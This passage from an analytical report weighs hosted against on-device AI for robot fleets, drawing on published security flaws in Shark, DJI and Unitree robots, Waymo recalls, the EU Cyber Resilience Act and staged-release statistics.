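Each of the other stages can take anything from minutes to months. For the robot that puts plastic on hot stoves, writing the change could mean adding a line to the system prompt, or collecting thousands of pictures of glass hobs and retraining the model. Checking means making sure the new version hasn't become worse at something else, such as recognising a table. A hosted model arguably needs a longer check than one running on the robot, because a mistake in it could reach every robot at once.

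A rollback lets engineers skip finding the cause and writing a change, which is partly why OpenAI could remove its sycophantic GPT-4o update within about two days of recognising the fault. But a rollback helps only if an earlier version lacks the flaw. If the model has mistaken hobs for worktops since its first release, no earlier version is safe, and the provider must go through all five stages or restrict the robots until it has.

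### The Shark vacuum flaw

The American company SharkNinja sells robot vacuums that connect to Amazon's cloud service so owners can control them with a phone app. Each vacuum holds a certificate, a file that proves its identity to the service. A security researcher who publishes as tokay0 took apart a vacuum he had bought and copied its certificate, which had far too many permissions. *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026), by the security company Malwarebytes, compares the system to a set of private inboxes, one for each vacuum. The copied certificate could put messages in other vacuums' inboxes, and a command placed there would run with full control of the receiving vacuum's software.

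tokay0 tried this only on vacuums he owned. With the certificate from one, he took over a different model, drove it around and watched the picture from its camera.

SharkNinja took 141 days to repair the flaw after he reported it. Most of the dates below come from his account, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
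|---|---|
| March 1 | tokay0 reports the flaw to SharkNinja |
| March 12 | SharkNinja acknowledges the report |
| April 27 | SharkNinja says the flaw is under review |
| July 3 | SharkNinja promises to finish by July 10 |
| July 13 | tokay0 publishes the flaw, which is still open |
| July 20 | tokay0 records the flaw as patched |
| July 21 | Tom's Hardware adds SharkNinja's statement that it has "completely addressed" the flaw |

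SharkNinja only had to narrow the certificates' permissions in its own Amazon account, and owners didn't have to install anything, so delivery probably took minutes or hours. Nearly all of the 141 days therefore went to the earlier stages, or to waiting between them. Outsiders can't tell how much of that time engineers spent working on the problem. The engineers did need to check that the new permissions weren't so narrow that they cut vacuums off from their owners' apps. But writing the new permissions was probably not very hard. CyberInsider (2026) reports that another Shark vacuum, with older firmware, had stricter permissions, which suggests that the company had already used a safer rule.

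SharkNinja's repair came 141 days after the private report but only seven days after publication. The company had promised a completion date before tokay0 published anything, so the repair may have been nearly finished by then, and publicity may not have made the difference. Publicity does seem to have made the difference at Pudu, which fixed its restaurant robots within two days of replying to a researcher who had contacted its clients.

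News reports disagree about whether the flaw is fixed because they appeared on different days. Malwarebytes correctly called it unpatched on July 17. It also said the flaw had been reported more than six months earlier, but by tokay0's dates it was four and a half months. Mirchandani (2026), in *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk*, still called it unpatched on the afternoon of July 20, the day of the repair. On July 28, Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, gave July 20 as the date of the patch.

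The server-side change may not have fixed everything. Edwin Shuttleworth, a security tester whom Rogerson quotes, identifies three weaknesses that made the attack possible. Poor protection inside the vacuum let someone copy its certificate, the cloud service gave that certificate access to other vacuums, and the vacuums ran commands that arrived from the cloud. Narrowing the permissions is enough to stop anyone from using one vacuum's certificate to access the others. But SharkNinja's statement does not mention the software on the vacuums, and if they still run commands from the cloud, an intruder on the company's servers could presumably send them some.

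### What the two Shark figures count

tokay0 watched the messages in one of Amazon's cloud regions for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 serial numbers belonging to Shark devices. Of these, 673,816, or 44%, sent a reply suggesting that they would accept commands. He did not try to control any of them, and Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) found no public evidence that anyone had attacked SharkNinja's customers.

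The smaller figure is therefore an estimate of how many vacuums an attacker could have commanded in one region on one day. The real total could be higher, because the figure excludes vacuums that were switched off or connected to another region. It could also be lower, if some vacuums that replied would have rejected a real command. Neither figure counts the certificates with excessive permissions. tokay0 said these were even harder to count, but an attacker needed only one of them to reach a whole region.

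### What server-side delivery saved

DJI repaired a similar flaw in its Romo vacuums much faster, finishing on February 10, about two weeks after it says it found the problem. Tatar (2026), in *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access*, reported on February 18 that DJI had patched the vacuums automatically. Both companies made their repairs on servers, but SharkNinja took about ten times as long as DJI. A company's willingness and ability to act on a report can evidently matter more than how it delivers the repair.

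Suppose that SharkNinja had needed the same 141 days to prepare an over-the-air update, and that half of the vacuums still without it had then installed it every 30 days. The vacuums would have stayed exposed for about 184 days on average after tokay0's report. A server-side change would have shortened this by just under a quarter.

But a day of exposure is probably more dangerous after a security flaw becomes public than before. Until July 13, an attacker would have had to discover the Shark flaw himself. After that, anyone could read how it worked, although tokay0 withheld the program he had used. An over-the-air update creates a similar risk even if nobody publishes the flaw, because attackers can compare the old software with the new and see what the company changed. Owners who are slow to install the update then face more people who know how to attack their robots. A server-side change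 gives attackers no new file to study, and the flaw may be fixed before they hear of it. Quick delivery therefore matters more for security flaws than its share of the repair time suggests.

This doesn't apply to ordinary accidents. A robot is no more likely to put a watering can on a hot stove after its maker announces the flaw, and it may be less likely to, because owners can then keep the robot out of the kitchen.

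Owners have more control when the flaw is on the robot and an update exists. Vacuum Wars reported that in 2026 the US government's cybersecurity agency warned of flaws in two Eufy robot vacuums with firmware older than version 1.6.4. A careful owner could install that version the same day, while Shark owners could only disconnect their vacuums from the network and wait for a fix.

### UniBLEed: one attack, repaired in two places

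In 2026, Unitree fixed the flaws behind one attack on its G1 humanoid partly on its servers and partly on the robots. The security researcher Olivier Laflamme found the flaws on the G1 EDU and published the attack, which he called UniBLEed, on August 27.

The attack began over Bluetooth, where any device near the robot could request a packet containing the robot's encrypted secret key. Only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt the packet, but it would do so for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot. The key let the attacker change the robot's Wi-Fi settings, and an overlong Wi-Fi password then made the robot join the attacker's network. The attacker could then send a 1,050-byte message to a program that had set aside only 500 bytes for it, and so run commands on the computer that controls the robot's movements.

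Laflamme found the cloud flaw in May. According to his timeline, which Paganini quotes, Unitree added the ownership check between July 1 and August 6. Laflamme says Unitree released firmware version 1.5.5.0 on September 1. This version reportedly blocks the attack, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Owners therefore waited between 26 and 62 days longer for the firmware than for the cloud repair, and they still had to install it.

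The comparison is useful because the company, the robot and the researcher were the same, but it doesn't isolate the effect of how the fixes were delivered. Paganini describes the Bluetooth and memory flaws as harder to fix than the missing ownership check, so some of the extra time probably went into writing and testing the firmware.

The cloud repair blocked the attack Laflamme had demonstrated, but The Hacker News notes that the same route still worked for anyone whose account was linked to the robot or who already had its key. An attacker who had collected keys in June could still have used them in August. Laflamme had also found a separate way to take over the robot, through its chatbot program, that didn't depend on the cloud service.

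Laflamme took full control of a G1 EDU himself, and he said that the ownership check stops his original attack. He showed that one infected robot could attack another, but he tested only two robots in one room, so it is uncertain how far an infection would spread through a warehouse. He has not checked whether version 1.5.5.0 works.

Official records did not yet show the repair when he published. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* gives the same range without naming a repaired version. On August 28, The Hacker News could not confirm a repaired version either. These accounts are consistent with a release on September 1.

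New firmware doesn't protect a robot that is switched off or whose owner never installs it. If half of the robots still on older firmware had installed version 1.5.5.0 in each 30-day period, about 11% would still have been running older firmware on December 4. With 90-day periods, 48% would have been. Both rates are hypothetical. A university laboratory that uses its one G1 daily might install the firmware within a day, while a robot in a shop window might go without it for years.

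Unitree has sometimes been much slower. The UniPwn flaws were still in its robots' firmware four months after researchers first contacted the company about them, according to IEEE Spectrum.

### A database of robot flaws

Individual cases may be unusual, so a count of many flaws would be better evidence. On December 2, 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, released an open database of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software they use. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which uses data up to November 16. Of the 255 records specific to robots, 127 (49.8%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of the records for AI software.

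Some of the flaws in the other 128 robot records may have been fixed. An analyst who looked up UniBLEed in the two official entries above would have found no repaired version, even though Unitree had closed the cloud part and, by Laflamme's account, later released firmware for the rest. Fixes to AI software may be easier to confirm because much of it is open source and anyone can see the change, while a robot maker may repair a flaw without announcing it. About 103 of the 128 unconfirmed records would have to be fixed for the true rate for robots to match the 90% for AI software. That seems like a lot of unannounced repairs, so robots probably do lag behind, but by less than the gap between the two percentages.

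Some flaws appear to have no repair. The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. Three researchers found that anyone connected to its internal Wi-Fi could open its control page without logging in, then steer it or trigger its emergency stop. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., INCIBE's advisory on these flaws lists no solution.

The database isn't a reliable comparison of hosted and on-device AI. Its "AI software" category probably consists largely of programs that developers install on their own machines, so a fix has to reach every copy. Modern Robotics & A.I. does not say whether the database includes hosted services. If it does, it may still miss many of their flaws, because companies can repair a server without telling anyone and often don't request a CVE number, the standard catalogue number for a published vulnerability. The Shark flaw had no CVE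 number when tokay0 published it, and he says that SharkNinja questioned whether it needed one. If hosted flaws are mostly missing, the database can't show how quickly companies repair them.

The figures are better evidence of how much a slow repair could matter. An attacker could exploit 167 of the 255 robot flaws over a network without logging in and without the owner doing anything. The group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, though it stresses that this is its own analysis and not a count of attacks. The group may also be biased, because VicOne, which helped build the database, sells security and so has an interest in robots looking insecure. The community's description on CTFtime, a website that lists hacking competitions, also names VicOne researchers as the organisers of its robot-hacking event.

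The database's main limitation is that it records only whether a fix exists, while the case for central hosting depends on how long robots keep running without it.

### How quickly owners install updates

No robot maker seems to publish how quickly its customers install updates, although the break-even point in the worked example depends heavily on that speed. A maker could easily measure it if its robots report their firmware version when they connect. For example, if 40% of the robots were still running the old version 30 days after a release, the number still running it would be halving about every 23 days.

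That calculation assumes, probably too optimistically, that every robot eventually gets the update. Suppose that a tenth of owners never install it and keep using their robots for another two years on average, while half of the others who still need it install it in each 30-day period. The mean exposure time rises from 43 days to 112, and about two-thirds of it comes from the tenth who never update. In the worked example, hosting would then cause more incidents than on-device models only if fleet-wide failures happened more often than about once every 22 months, compared with once every five years in the earlier calculation. Because the typical owner's delay doesn't reflect the owners who never update, the most useful figure for a survey to record may be the share of robots still running old software after a year.

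Sometimes no fix is available for owners to install. CODESYS is software that companies use to program and run industrial controllers, the computers that operate factory machines. In December 2026, *Critical CODESYS Flaw Lets Hackers Take Over Industrial Controllers Without a Password* (The Hacker News) reported a flaw that affected 26 products, with fixes available for 13. The software may be comparable to a robot's, but these figures don't show how many factories installed the available fixes.

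Small robot companies may also lack a way to send updates to the whole fleet. If an engineer has to spend half an hour connecting to each robot and updating it, 200 robots take 100 hours. Running the model on a server would let the engineer update it once for every robot, but they would still have to update each robot's motor software, radios and operating system by hand. Fixing UniBLEed's Bluetooth flaws, for example, would have required new firmware on each G1 whether its AI ran on the robot or on a server.

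### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

European law will soon add pressure to supply fixes and to install them. The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and can connect to a network, including most commercial robots. Cars and medical devices have separate rules.

Since September 11, 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents. These duties also cover products that were on sale before the law applied.

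The main duties begin on December 11, 2027. Products that manufacturers put on the market from then on must be able to receive security updates. Manufacturers must deal with flaws without delay and provide free security updates for at least five years, unless people are expected to use the product for less time. Where appropriate, the product must install security updates automatically unless the owner turns this off.

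The reporting deadlines might have made no difference to the Shark case. Nobody has found evidence that attackers exploited that flaw, so the 24-hour duty would not have applied even if it had been in force in March. The duty to repair flaws without delay seems more relevant, but the law sets no deadline in days, so regulators and courts will have to decide whether 141 days is too long.

A hosted model can fall under the Act too. The Act treats remote computing as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for developing it and the product can't perform one of its functions without it. A company that builds a robot and runs its model on a server would have to repair both the robot and the model. The Act is less clear when the robot maker rents access to another company's model.

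Automatic installation may matter most for the choice between hosted and on-device models, because hosting saves little time once robots update themselves overnight. The requirement concerns security updates, so a manufacturer might still ask owners to approve a change that only makes the robot better at recognising stoves. The Act also notes that an automatic update could interrupt industrial work, so factory owners may keep deciding when to update their robots. If they update slowly, hosting could remain the faster way to deliver fixes in factories for longer than in homes.

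## Whether fleet-wide fixes work in robotaxis

A fix that reaches every robot quickly is useful only if it works. Robotaxis are the best-documented test of whether such fixes work. When a robotaxi company decides that its cars have a safety defect, it must report the defect to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the report. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns every car in its fleet. It knows which software each car has and doesn't have to wait for customers to install an update.

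Robotaxis run their driving software in the car, so they provide evidence about central control but not about centrally hosted models. Waymo corrects its cars with over-the-air updates, new maps and rules about where and when they may drive.

A recall of this kind doesn't usually require cars to go back to a garage, and it may come long after the repair. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 copies of software that predated a November 2024 release, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). A recall may also cover thousands of cars after only a handful have malfunctioned, because cars with the same software share its flaws. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also recalled its fleet in July 2026.

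### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began driving on too soon after stopping for such buses. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then classified some cars waiting for a school bus as being in its way, and they drove past it.

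Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. On October 30 an internal safety committee decided to send out a hotfix, a correction released outside the normal schedule. Waymo tested it and installed it gradually on all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and November 17. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this behaviour.

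The last repair came 56 days after the first known case. The committee made its decision after 38 days, the first car received the hotfix 6 days later, and installation took the remaining 12. A hosted model could have saved at most those 12 days, and probably fewer, because Waymo chose to install the hotfix gradually and a careful provider might also switch its robots to a new hosted model gradually.

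The cars kept passing school buses. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that the Austin school district counted five violations in November and another on December 1. Some of the cars in the November violations may not have received the hotfix yet, but according to Waymo's dates, the car in the December violation already had it.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the problem. The agency said most incidents it identified in its earlier investigation happened after Waymo finished installing the hotfix on November 17, 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*.

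At least one later incident seems to have had a different cause. On the morning of January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. This preliminary account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

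This car would have passed the bus even if the hotfix had worked as intended. The hotfix changed how Waymo's cars choose between waiting and getting out of the way, but it could not stop a human assistant from giving a wrong answer. Preventing the next such incident might require clearer video for the assistants, better training, or a rule that the car stays put when its own camera data contradicts the answer.

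### Flooded roads

Waymo responded fastest to flooding. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. The same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to further restrict when and where its cars might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. The restriction covered all 3,791 affected vehicles.

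The restriction did not enable the cars to stop at deep water. On May 11, three weeks later, NHTSA wrote to Waymo in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that the permanent remedy was still under development and that the company still had to submit a description of it. In the meantime, passengers' safety depended on Waymo predicting where roads would flood. A rule based on the weather would probably not keep cars off a road flooded by a burst water main on a dry day.

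Waymo described the new restrictions as additional, which suggests that it already had some and that they hadn't kept this car away from the water. A fleet-wide restriction can take effect within hours but still be too narrow.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has tried several times to keep its cars out of freeway construction zones. The first attempt followed six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on one day, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo then restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes to help the cars recognise and respond to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way.

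Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it could find and address the causes. It began installing new software on June 16, started returning cars to freeways on June 25, and by June 29 had updated every vehicle capable of driving without a human. The update was meant to make the cars better at recognising construction zones, less likely to enter them to avoid another hazard, and slower inside them. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

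Eight more incidents followed between October 1 and November 6. Waymo updated its software again on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed for construction.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their repeated entries into active construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo soon stopped freeway trips nationwide, and on November 19 it filed a new recall. It covered 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One press report gave the number as 3,871, according to *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* (The Machine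 Record), but that is the figure from June. Waymo said that nobody had been hurt and that it was still working on a remedy.

The autumn incidents therefore came after a completed repair, and the last three came after a second one. The June recall concerned construction zones and covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, while the November recall concerned closed lanes in general and added the sixth generation. So some of the autumn incidents may have involved cars or closures that the June recall didn't cover. But the cars that drove past cones on November 9 did much the same thing as the cars in May. The June update may have made such incidents rarer, but it didn't end them.

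The clusters also show that separate copies of the same software can fail on the same day when they meet similar roadworks.

### Restriction and repair compared

On the day it filed the closed-lane recall, Waymo filed another covering intersections where people direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed a police officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo completed the update on November 6, about two weeks before filing the recall.

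| Flaw | Restriction | Repair installed | Known incidents after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | None in the recall report | November 5–17, 2025 | Yes, a majority of those reported |
| Driving into floods | Same day, April 20, 2026 | Still in development on May 11, 2026 | Not applicable by that date |
| Entering freeway construction zones | April 20 and May 19, 2026 | June 16–29, 2026 | Eleven in October and November |
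| Entering closed freeway lanes | November 2026, nationwide | Still in development on November 20, 2026 | Not applicable by that date |
| Misreading hand signals | None reported | Completed November 6, 2026 | None reported by the end of November |

Waymo imposed a restriction within about a day in the flood case and after the May freeway incidents, but the freeway repair took another six weeks to reach every car. Incidents continued after the two repairs with the longest track records, those for school buses and freeway construction. The hand-signal repair may be an exception, but three or four weeks without a reported failure is weak evidence because the situation is rare.

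Recalls leave out the flaws that Waymo caught in testing and perhaps many minor ones that it corrected for good, so we can't use these cases to estimate what share of repairs fail. But they do show that a company with full control of its fleet can install a repair on every car and still have the problem.

These cases are also weak evidence of how safe robotaxis are overall. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and it reported no collisions from the school-bus flaw or the closed-lane incidents.

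### Could more driving or better reporting explain the later incidents?

The later incidents could reflect a larger fleet and closer scrutiny rather than failed repairs, and this explanation is somewhat plausible for school buses. NHTSA's statement that a majority of the incidents came after the hotfix is compatible with a fairly effective hotfix, because the period after it was much longer. The flaw was widespread for about two months before the hotfix was complete. Nearly twelve months then passed before NHTSA opened its query, about nine of them during school terms. If the hotfix had done nothing and everything else had stayed the same, roughly 82% of the incidents would have come after it. If it had prevented three-quarters of those later incidents, slightly more than half of the total would still have come after it, because 9 × ¼ is more than 2.

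Waymo's fleet also grew. Its recalls covered 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 and 4,488 in November 2026, an increase of 46%, although they did not cover exactly the same kinds of vehicle. Reporting probably improved as well. NHTSA opened its first investigation on October 17, 2025, a month before Waymo finished installing the hotfix. The investigation gave school districts more reason to check their bus camera recordings and report what they found.

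To separate these explanations, investigators need the rate of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped school bus for each software version. Suppose cars passed illegally 20 times in 10,000 encounters before a fix and 30 times in 60,000 afterwards. The count would have risen by half, but the rate would have fallen from 0.2% to 0.05%. Waymo probably has the records to calculate these rates, and NHTSA can ask for them.

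The freeway data are too sparse for a similar calculation. Waymo listed 13 incidents in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. Allowing for the larger fleet, that is about 30% fewer per car. But 15 of the 24 incidents happened on three days, so one more badly marked closure could have reversed the result. Freeway mileage would be a better basis for comparison than fleet size, and the cars drove fewer freeway miles in the spring because of the restrictions.

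More driving and better reporting can explain why many incidents followed a repair, but not why any did, since extra miles would not bring back a flaw that had been completely removed. Either the repair was only partial, a later change undid it, or the incidents had other causes, like the remote assistant's mistake in Austin. NHTSA's query is meant to find out which.

### When companies choose not to restrict

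Waymo could have protected children in Austin without repairing anything, by keeping its cars off the road when school buses usually pick up and drop off students. The school district asked it to do this, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. At least one of its cars was still on the road at 7:55 a.m. on January 12, when it passed the bus.

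The reason was probably the number of trips Waymo would lose. Keeping cars away from likely floods loses some trips in bad weather, while stopping every school morning and afternoon would lose trips at busy times all year. This only partly explains the freeway decisions. In May, Waymo stopped freeway trips one day after seven cars had entered construction lanes. In November, it took about a week to stop them, and California had already imposed its own ban by then.

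The maker of a household robot would face the same choice. Barring its robots from carrying things in kitchens would keep plastic off hot stoves, but many owners will have bought the robot largely for kitchen work, so the maker might prefer to wait for a repair. Central control lets the maker impose a restriction quickly, but unless a regulator steps in, the decision is left to a company that loses money by imposing it.

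A restriction can also move the danger elsewhere. A robotaxi that can't use the freeway has to take city streets, where it meets more pedestrians and cyclists. If a home robot refuses to carry a pan of boiling water, its owner has to carry the pan. Either restriction may still be worthwhile, but a company that counts only the incidents it prevents will overestimate the benefit.

### Why a repair can make something else worse

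In ordinary software, a programmer can often add a rule for one situation without affecting others, but a learned model usually has no separate rule for school buses. The numbers that help it recognise a stopped bus also help it recognise a parked delivery van, so training it further on pictures of buses can change how it treats vans. If the new examples include few vans, the training does little to preserve what the model already does well. When something that used to work stops working, engineers call it a regression.

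The school-bus flaw was itself a regression. The feature that kept cars from blocking priority vehicles already existed, but it caused this behaviour only after the August 2025 release changed how the cars made predictions. OpenAI described a similar interaction in its GPT-4o update, which combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. Waymo's report doesn't say whether the new prediction method was a learned model, so the case is good evidence that updates to a complicated driving system can cause regressions, but weaker evidence that retraining can.

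Even without an unexpected interaction, engineers may have to trade one danger against another. In May, Waymo's cars entered construction lanes partly because they gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, and the June update changed how the cars weigh those hazards against closed lanes. But if a lorry stops suddenly in front of a car, an empty coned-off lane beside it may be the safest place to go. A car that avoids cones too strictly could hit the lorry. Similarly, a car that waits too strictly for a school bus could block an ambulance. Waymo has reported neither problem, but its engineers would have to check for both.

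A similar trade-off applies to the household robot. If engineers taught it to treat every shiny black surface as a stove, it would stop melting watering cans, but it might also avoid a black glass table and put the can on the floor, where somebody could trip over it.

A repair for a rare situation can do more harm than good if it makes the fleet worse at handling a common one. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 stopped school buses a day and handles 10% of them wrongly. A repair that cuts this to 1% prevents 90 mistakes a day. But if the fleet also has a million ordinary encounters with other vehicles a day, and the repair causes an unnecessary hard stop in 1 of every 10,000, it adds 100 hard stops a day. Whether the repair is worthwhile depends on how dangerous each kind of mistake is.

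Rare regressions are hard to find before release. To be 95% confident that a new version mishandles a situation less than once in 10,000 times, engineers need about 30,000 trials of that situation without a mistake. Replaying old recordings can easily provide many trials, but it doesn't show how other drivers would have reacted to the new version's choices. Simulation can show this if the simulated drivers behave like real ones. Engineers also have to think of the situation to test it, and someone who has changed how a car predicts traffic may not think to check whether it still waits for a school bus.

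The worked example assumed that a fleet-wide failure would make a tenth of the robots cause an incident. The August 2025 release led to 12 known citations among 3,067 vehicles, so at most about 0.4% of the fleet received one. That count misses illegal passes that weren't cited, but it suggests that an ordinary bad release may do far less damage than the example assumed, though an attacker would have no reason to limit the damage.

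A failed repair delays the fix equally for hosted and on-device models, but each new attempt is another change that could go wrong across the fleet. In the worked example, where engineers need one attempt per flaw, hosting is safer only if each change has less than about a 4% chance of causing a fleet-wide failure. If they needed two attempts, that limit would fall to about 2%.

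## Designs that keep fast repair and limit shared failure

Engineers have several ways to keep one mistake or one stolen key from affecting a whole fleet. Each takes money, time or extra work, and few of the designs published for robots include measurements. In the worked example's terms, a design helps if it makes fleet-wide failures rarer (a lower p) or reduces the share of robots they harm (a lower q), without greatly increasing the time robots run with a known flaw (T).

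### Credentials that work for one robot

The simplest protection is to give each robot its own key and have the server accept that key only for requests about that robot. With this check, DJI's token and Shark's certificate would each have given access only to the vacuum it came from.

Credentials can also expire. In their conference talk *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems*, Bogle and Corpuz (2026) describe how Agility Robotics runs its humanoid robots in warehouses and factories. They require each device's identity to be unique, short-lived and revocable. If a credential lasts a day, someone who copies it can't use it after that day unless they also copied whatever the robot uses to renew it.

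But short-lived credentials create a new way for robots to fail together. If the credentials last an hour and the server that renews them is down for two, every robot loses its connection. The slides don't include how long Agility's credentials last. They list credentials, software and AI models as things the company sends over the air, so an intruder in the over-the-air system might be able to replace the credentials too.

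The damage from a break-in also depends on what the server stores. Uptane, a standard for updating the software in cars, gives each computer in a car its own key. If the manufacturer chooses the faster type of key, the server must hold a copy of each one, and a break-in could force the manufacturer to replace the keys in every vehicle. With the slower type, the server needs only the public half of each key, which an attacker can't use to impersonate a car.

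Separate credentials do nothing about a faulty hosted model, or about an intruder on the model's server, who doesn't need any robot's key.

### Separate groups of robots

A provider can divide its fleet into groups, each with its own servers and keys. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a design that gives each customer's robots a separate cloud account and certificates for that account. An intruder in one account would then reach only one customer's robots. However, a shared program creates the accounts and issues the certificates, so it would need especially strong protection.

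*A reference architecture for robot fleets* (Bensoussan, 2026), by a consultant who builds such systems, proposes a similar separation by site. The robots have no internet access. A server at each site connects to a central hub, but the hub never opens a connection to a site, and no site can reach another. This should stop an infection from spreading between sites over the network. But every site gets its software from the same hub, so a bad release or an intruder at the hub could still reach the whole fleet.

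The best measurements of how well faults can be contained come from *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), in which 96 robots practised packaging phones for a working day while their shared model ran in the cloud. Something broke about every 22 minutes, usually a computer or network connection. The system restarted only the affected parts, and the fleet lost 1.3% of its working time to faults. The researchers replayed the day's records and estimated that a ten-minute restart of the whole fleet after each fault would have cut completed attempts by 26%.

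The breakdowns were accidental, and staff stood by to reset the robots. The experiment didn't test whether the system could contain an intruder or a bad version of the model, which all the robots would eventually have received.

Grouping can save lives even if it prevents no incidents. In the earlier example, a fleet-wide failure every ten years injured 1,000 people in one city and killed 46, because its hospitals could treat only 100 at once. Suppose the provider splits the fleet into ten groups, each of which still fails once every ten years on average. About one group then fails each year, injuring 100 people, all of whom the hospitals can treat. The average number of injuries stays at 100 a year, but deaths from shared failures fall from 4.6 a year to about 1.

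That calculation assumes the groups fail at different times. If all ten servers run the same program, an attacker who finds a flaw can use it against them one after another. The provider also has to deliver every repair ten times and pay for ten servers that can't easily share spare capacity.

### What a staged release can detect

A staged release sends a change to a few robots first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. With a hosted model, a provider can direct 100 robots to the new version and leave the other 9,900 on the old one. Engineers call the first group canaries.

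*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes four steps for releasing a new version of a robot's AI. The new version first runs in shadow, receiving data from the robots but not moving them. A few robots then use it. Engineers compare it with the old version on measures such as unsafe actions, delays and human interventions, separately for each kind of situation. Finally, limits set in advance determine whether the release continues or the robots return to the old version.

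In the paper's hypothetical example, a camera update leaves a robot's success rate at 96%, but the slowest 1% of its control cycles now take at least 128 milliseconds instead of 72, which exceeds the 100-millisecond deadline. The operator should restrict the robot's movement and freeze the release without waiting for a collision.

Rare accidents are much harder to catch. If each robot has a chance r of causing an incident each day, the chance of seeing at least one incident in n robot-days is

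1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The stove flaw in the worked example has an r of 0.0001. If 100 robots run a new version with a flaw like this for one day, the chance of seeing an incident is about 1%. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 30,000 robot-days.

| Incidents caused by the flaw | Chance that 100 robots reveal it in a day | Robot-days for a 95% chance | Time this takes with 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10 robot-days | Over 99.9% | 29 | Under a day |
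| 1 per 100 | 63% | 300 | 3 days |
| 1 per 1,000 | 10% | 3,000 | 30 days |
| 1 per 10,000 | 1% | 30,000 | 300 days |
| 1 per million | 0.01% | 3 million | 82 years |

A small trial therefore catches crashes and common faults but misses most rare dangerous behaviour. It would still help with a failure like the one in the worked example, which made a tenth of the robots cause an incident. A day's trial with 100 robots would almost certainly reveal such a fault, after about 10 incidents instead of 1,000. It would not reveal a fault that appears only on a holiday when everyone is cooking, or a malicious change that an attacker has set to activate a month later.

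Even the figure of 30,000 robot-days is optimistic, because it is right only if every incident is the new version's fault. Suppose the old version causes one incident per 10,000 robot-days and the new one doubles that rate. In 90,000 robot-days, or nine days of the whole fleet's work, engineers would expect 18 incidents instead of 9. If they raised the alarm at 15 incidents, they would catch the change about 79% of the time and raise a false alarm about 4% of the time.

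Engineers can learn faster by counting near misses. If a robot reaches towards a hot stove with something plastic 100 times for every time it lets go, a trial with 100 robots needs about three days instead of 300. Shadow running can also help, and it is easier with a hosted model because the robots' images already reach the server. The provider could run the new model on images from all 10,000 robots and collect 30,000 robot-days in three days. That would roughly double its computing costs during the trial, and a person or another program would have to identify which proposed movements were dangerous. Because the old model is still moving the robots, a shadow trial can't test how the new model would handle the results of its own mistakes.

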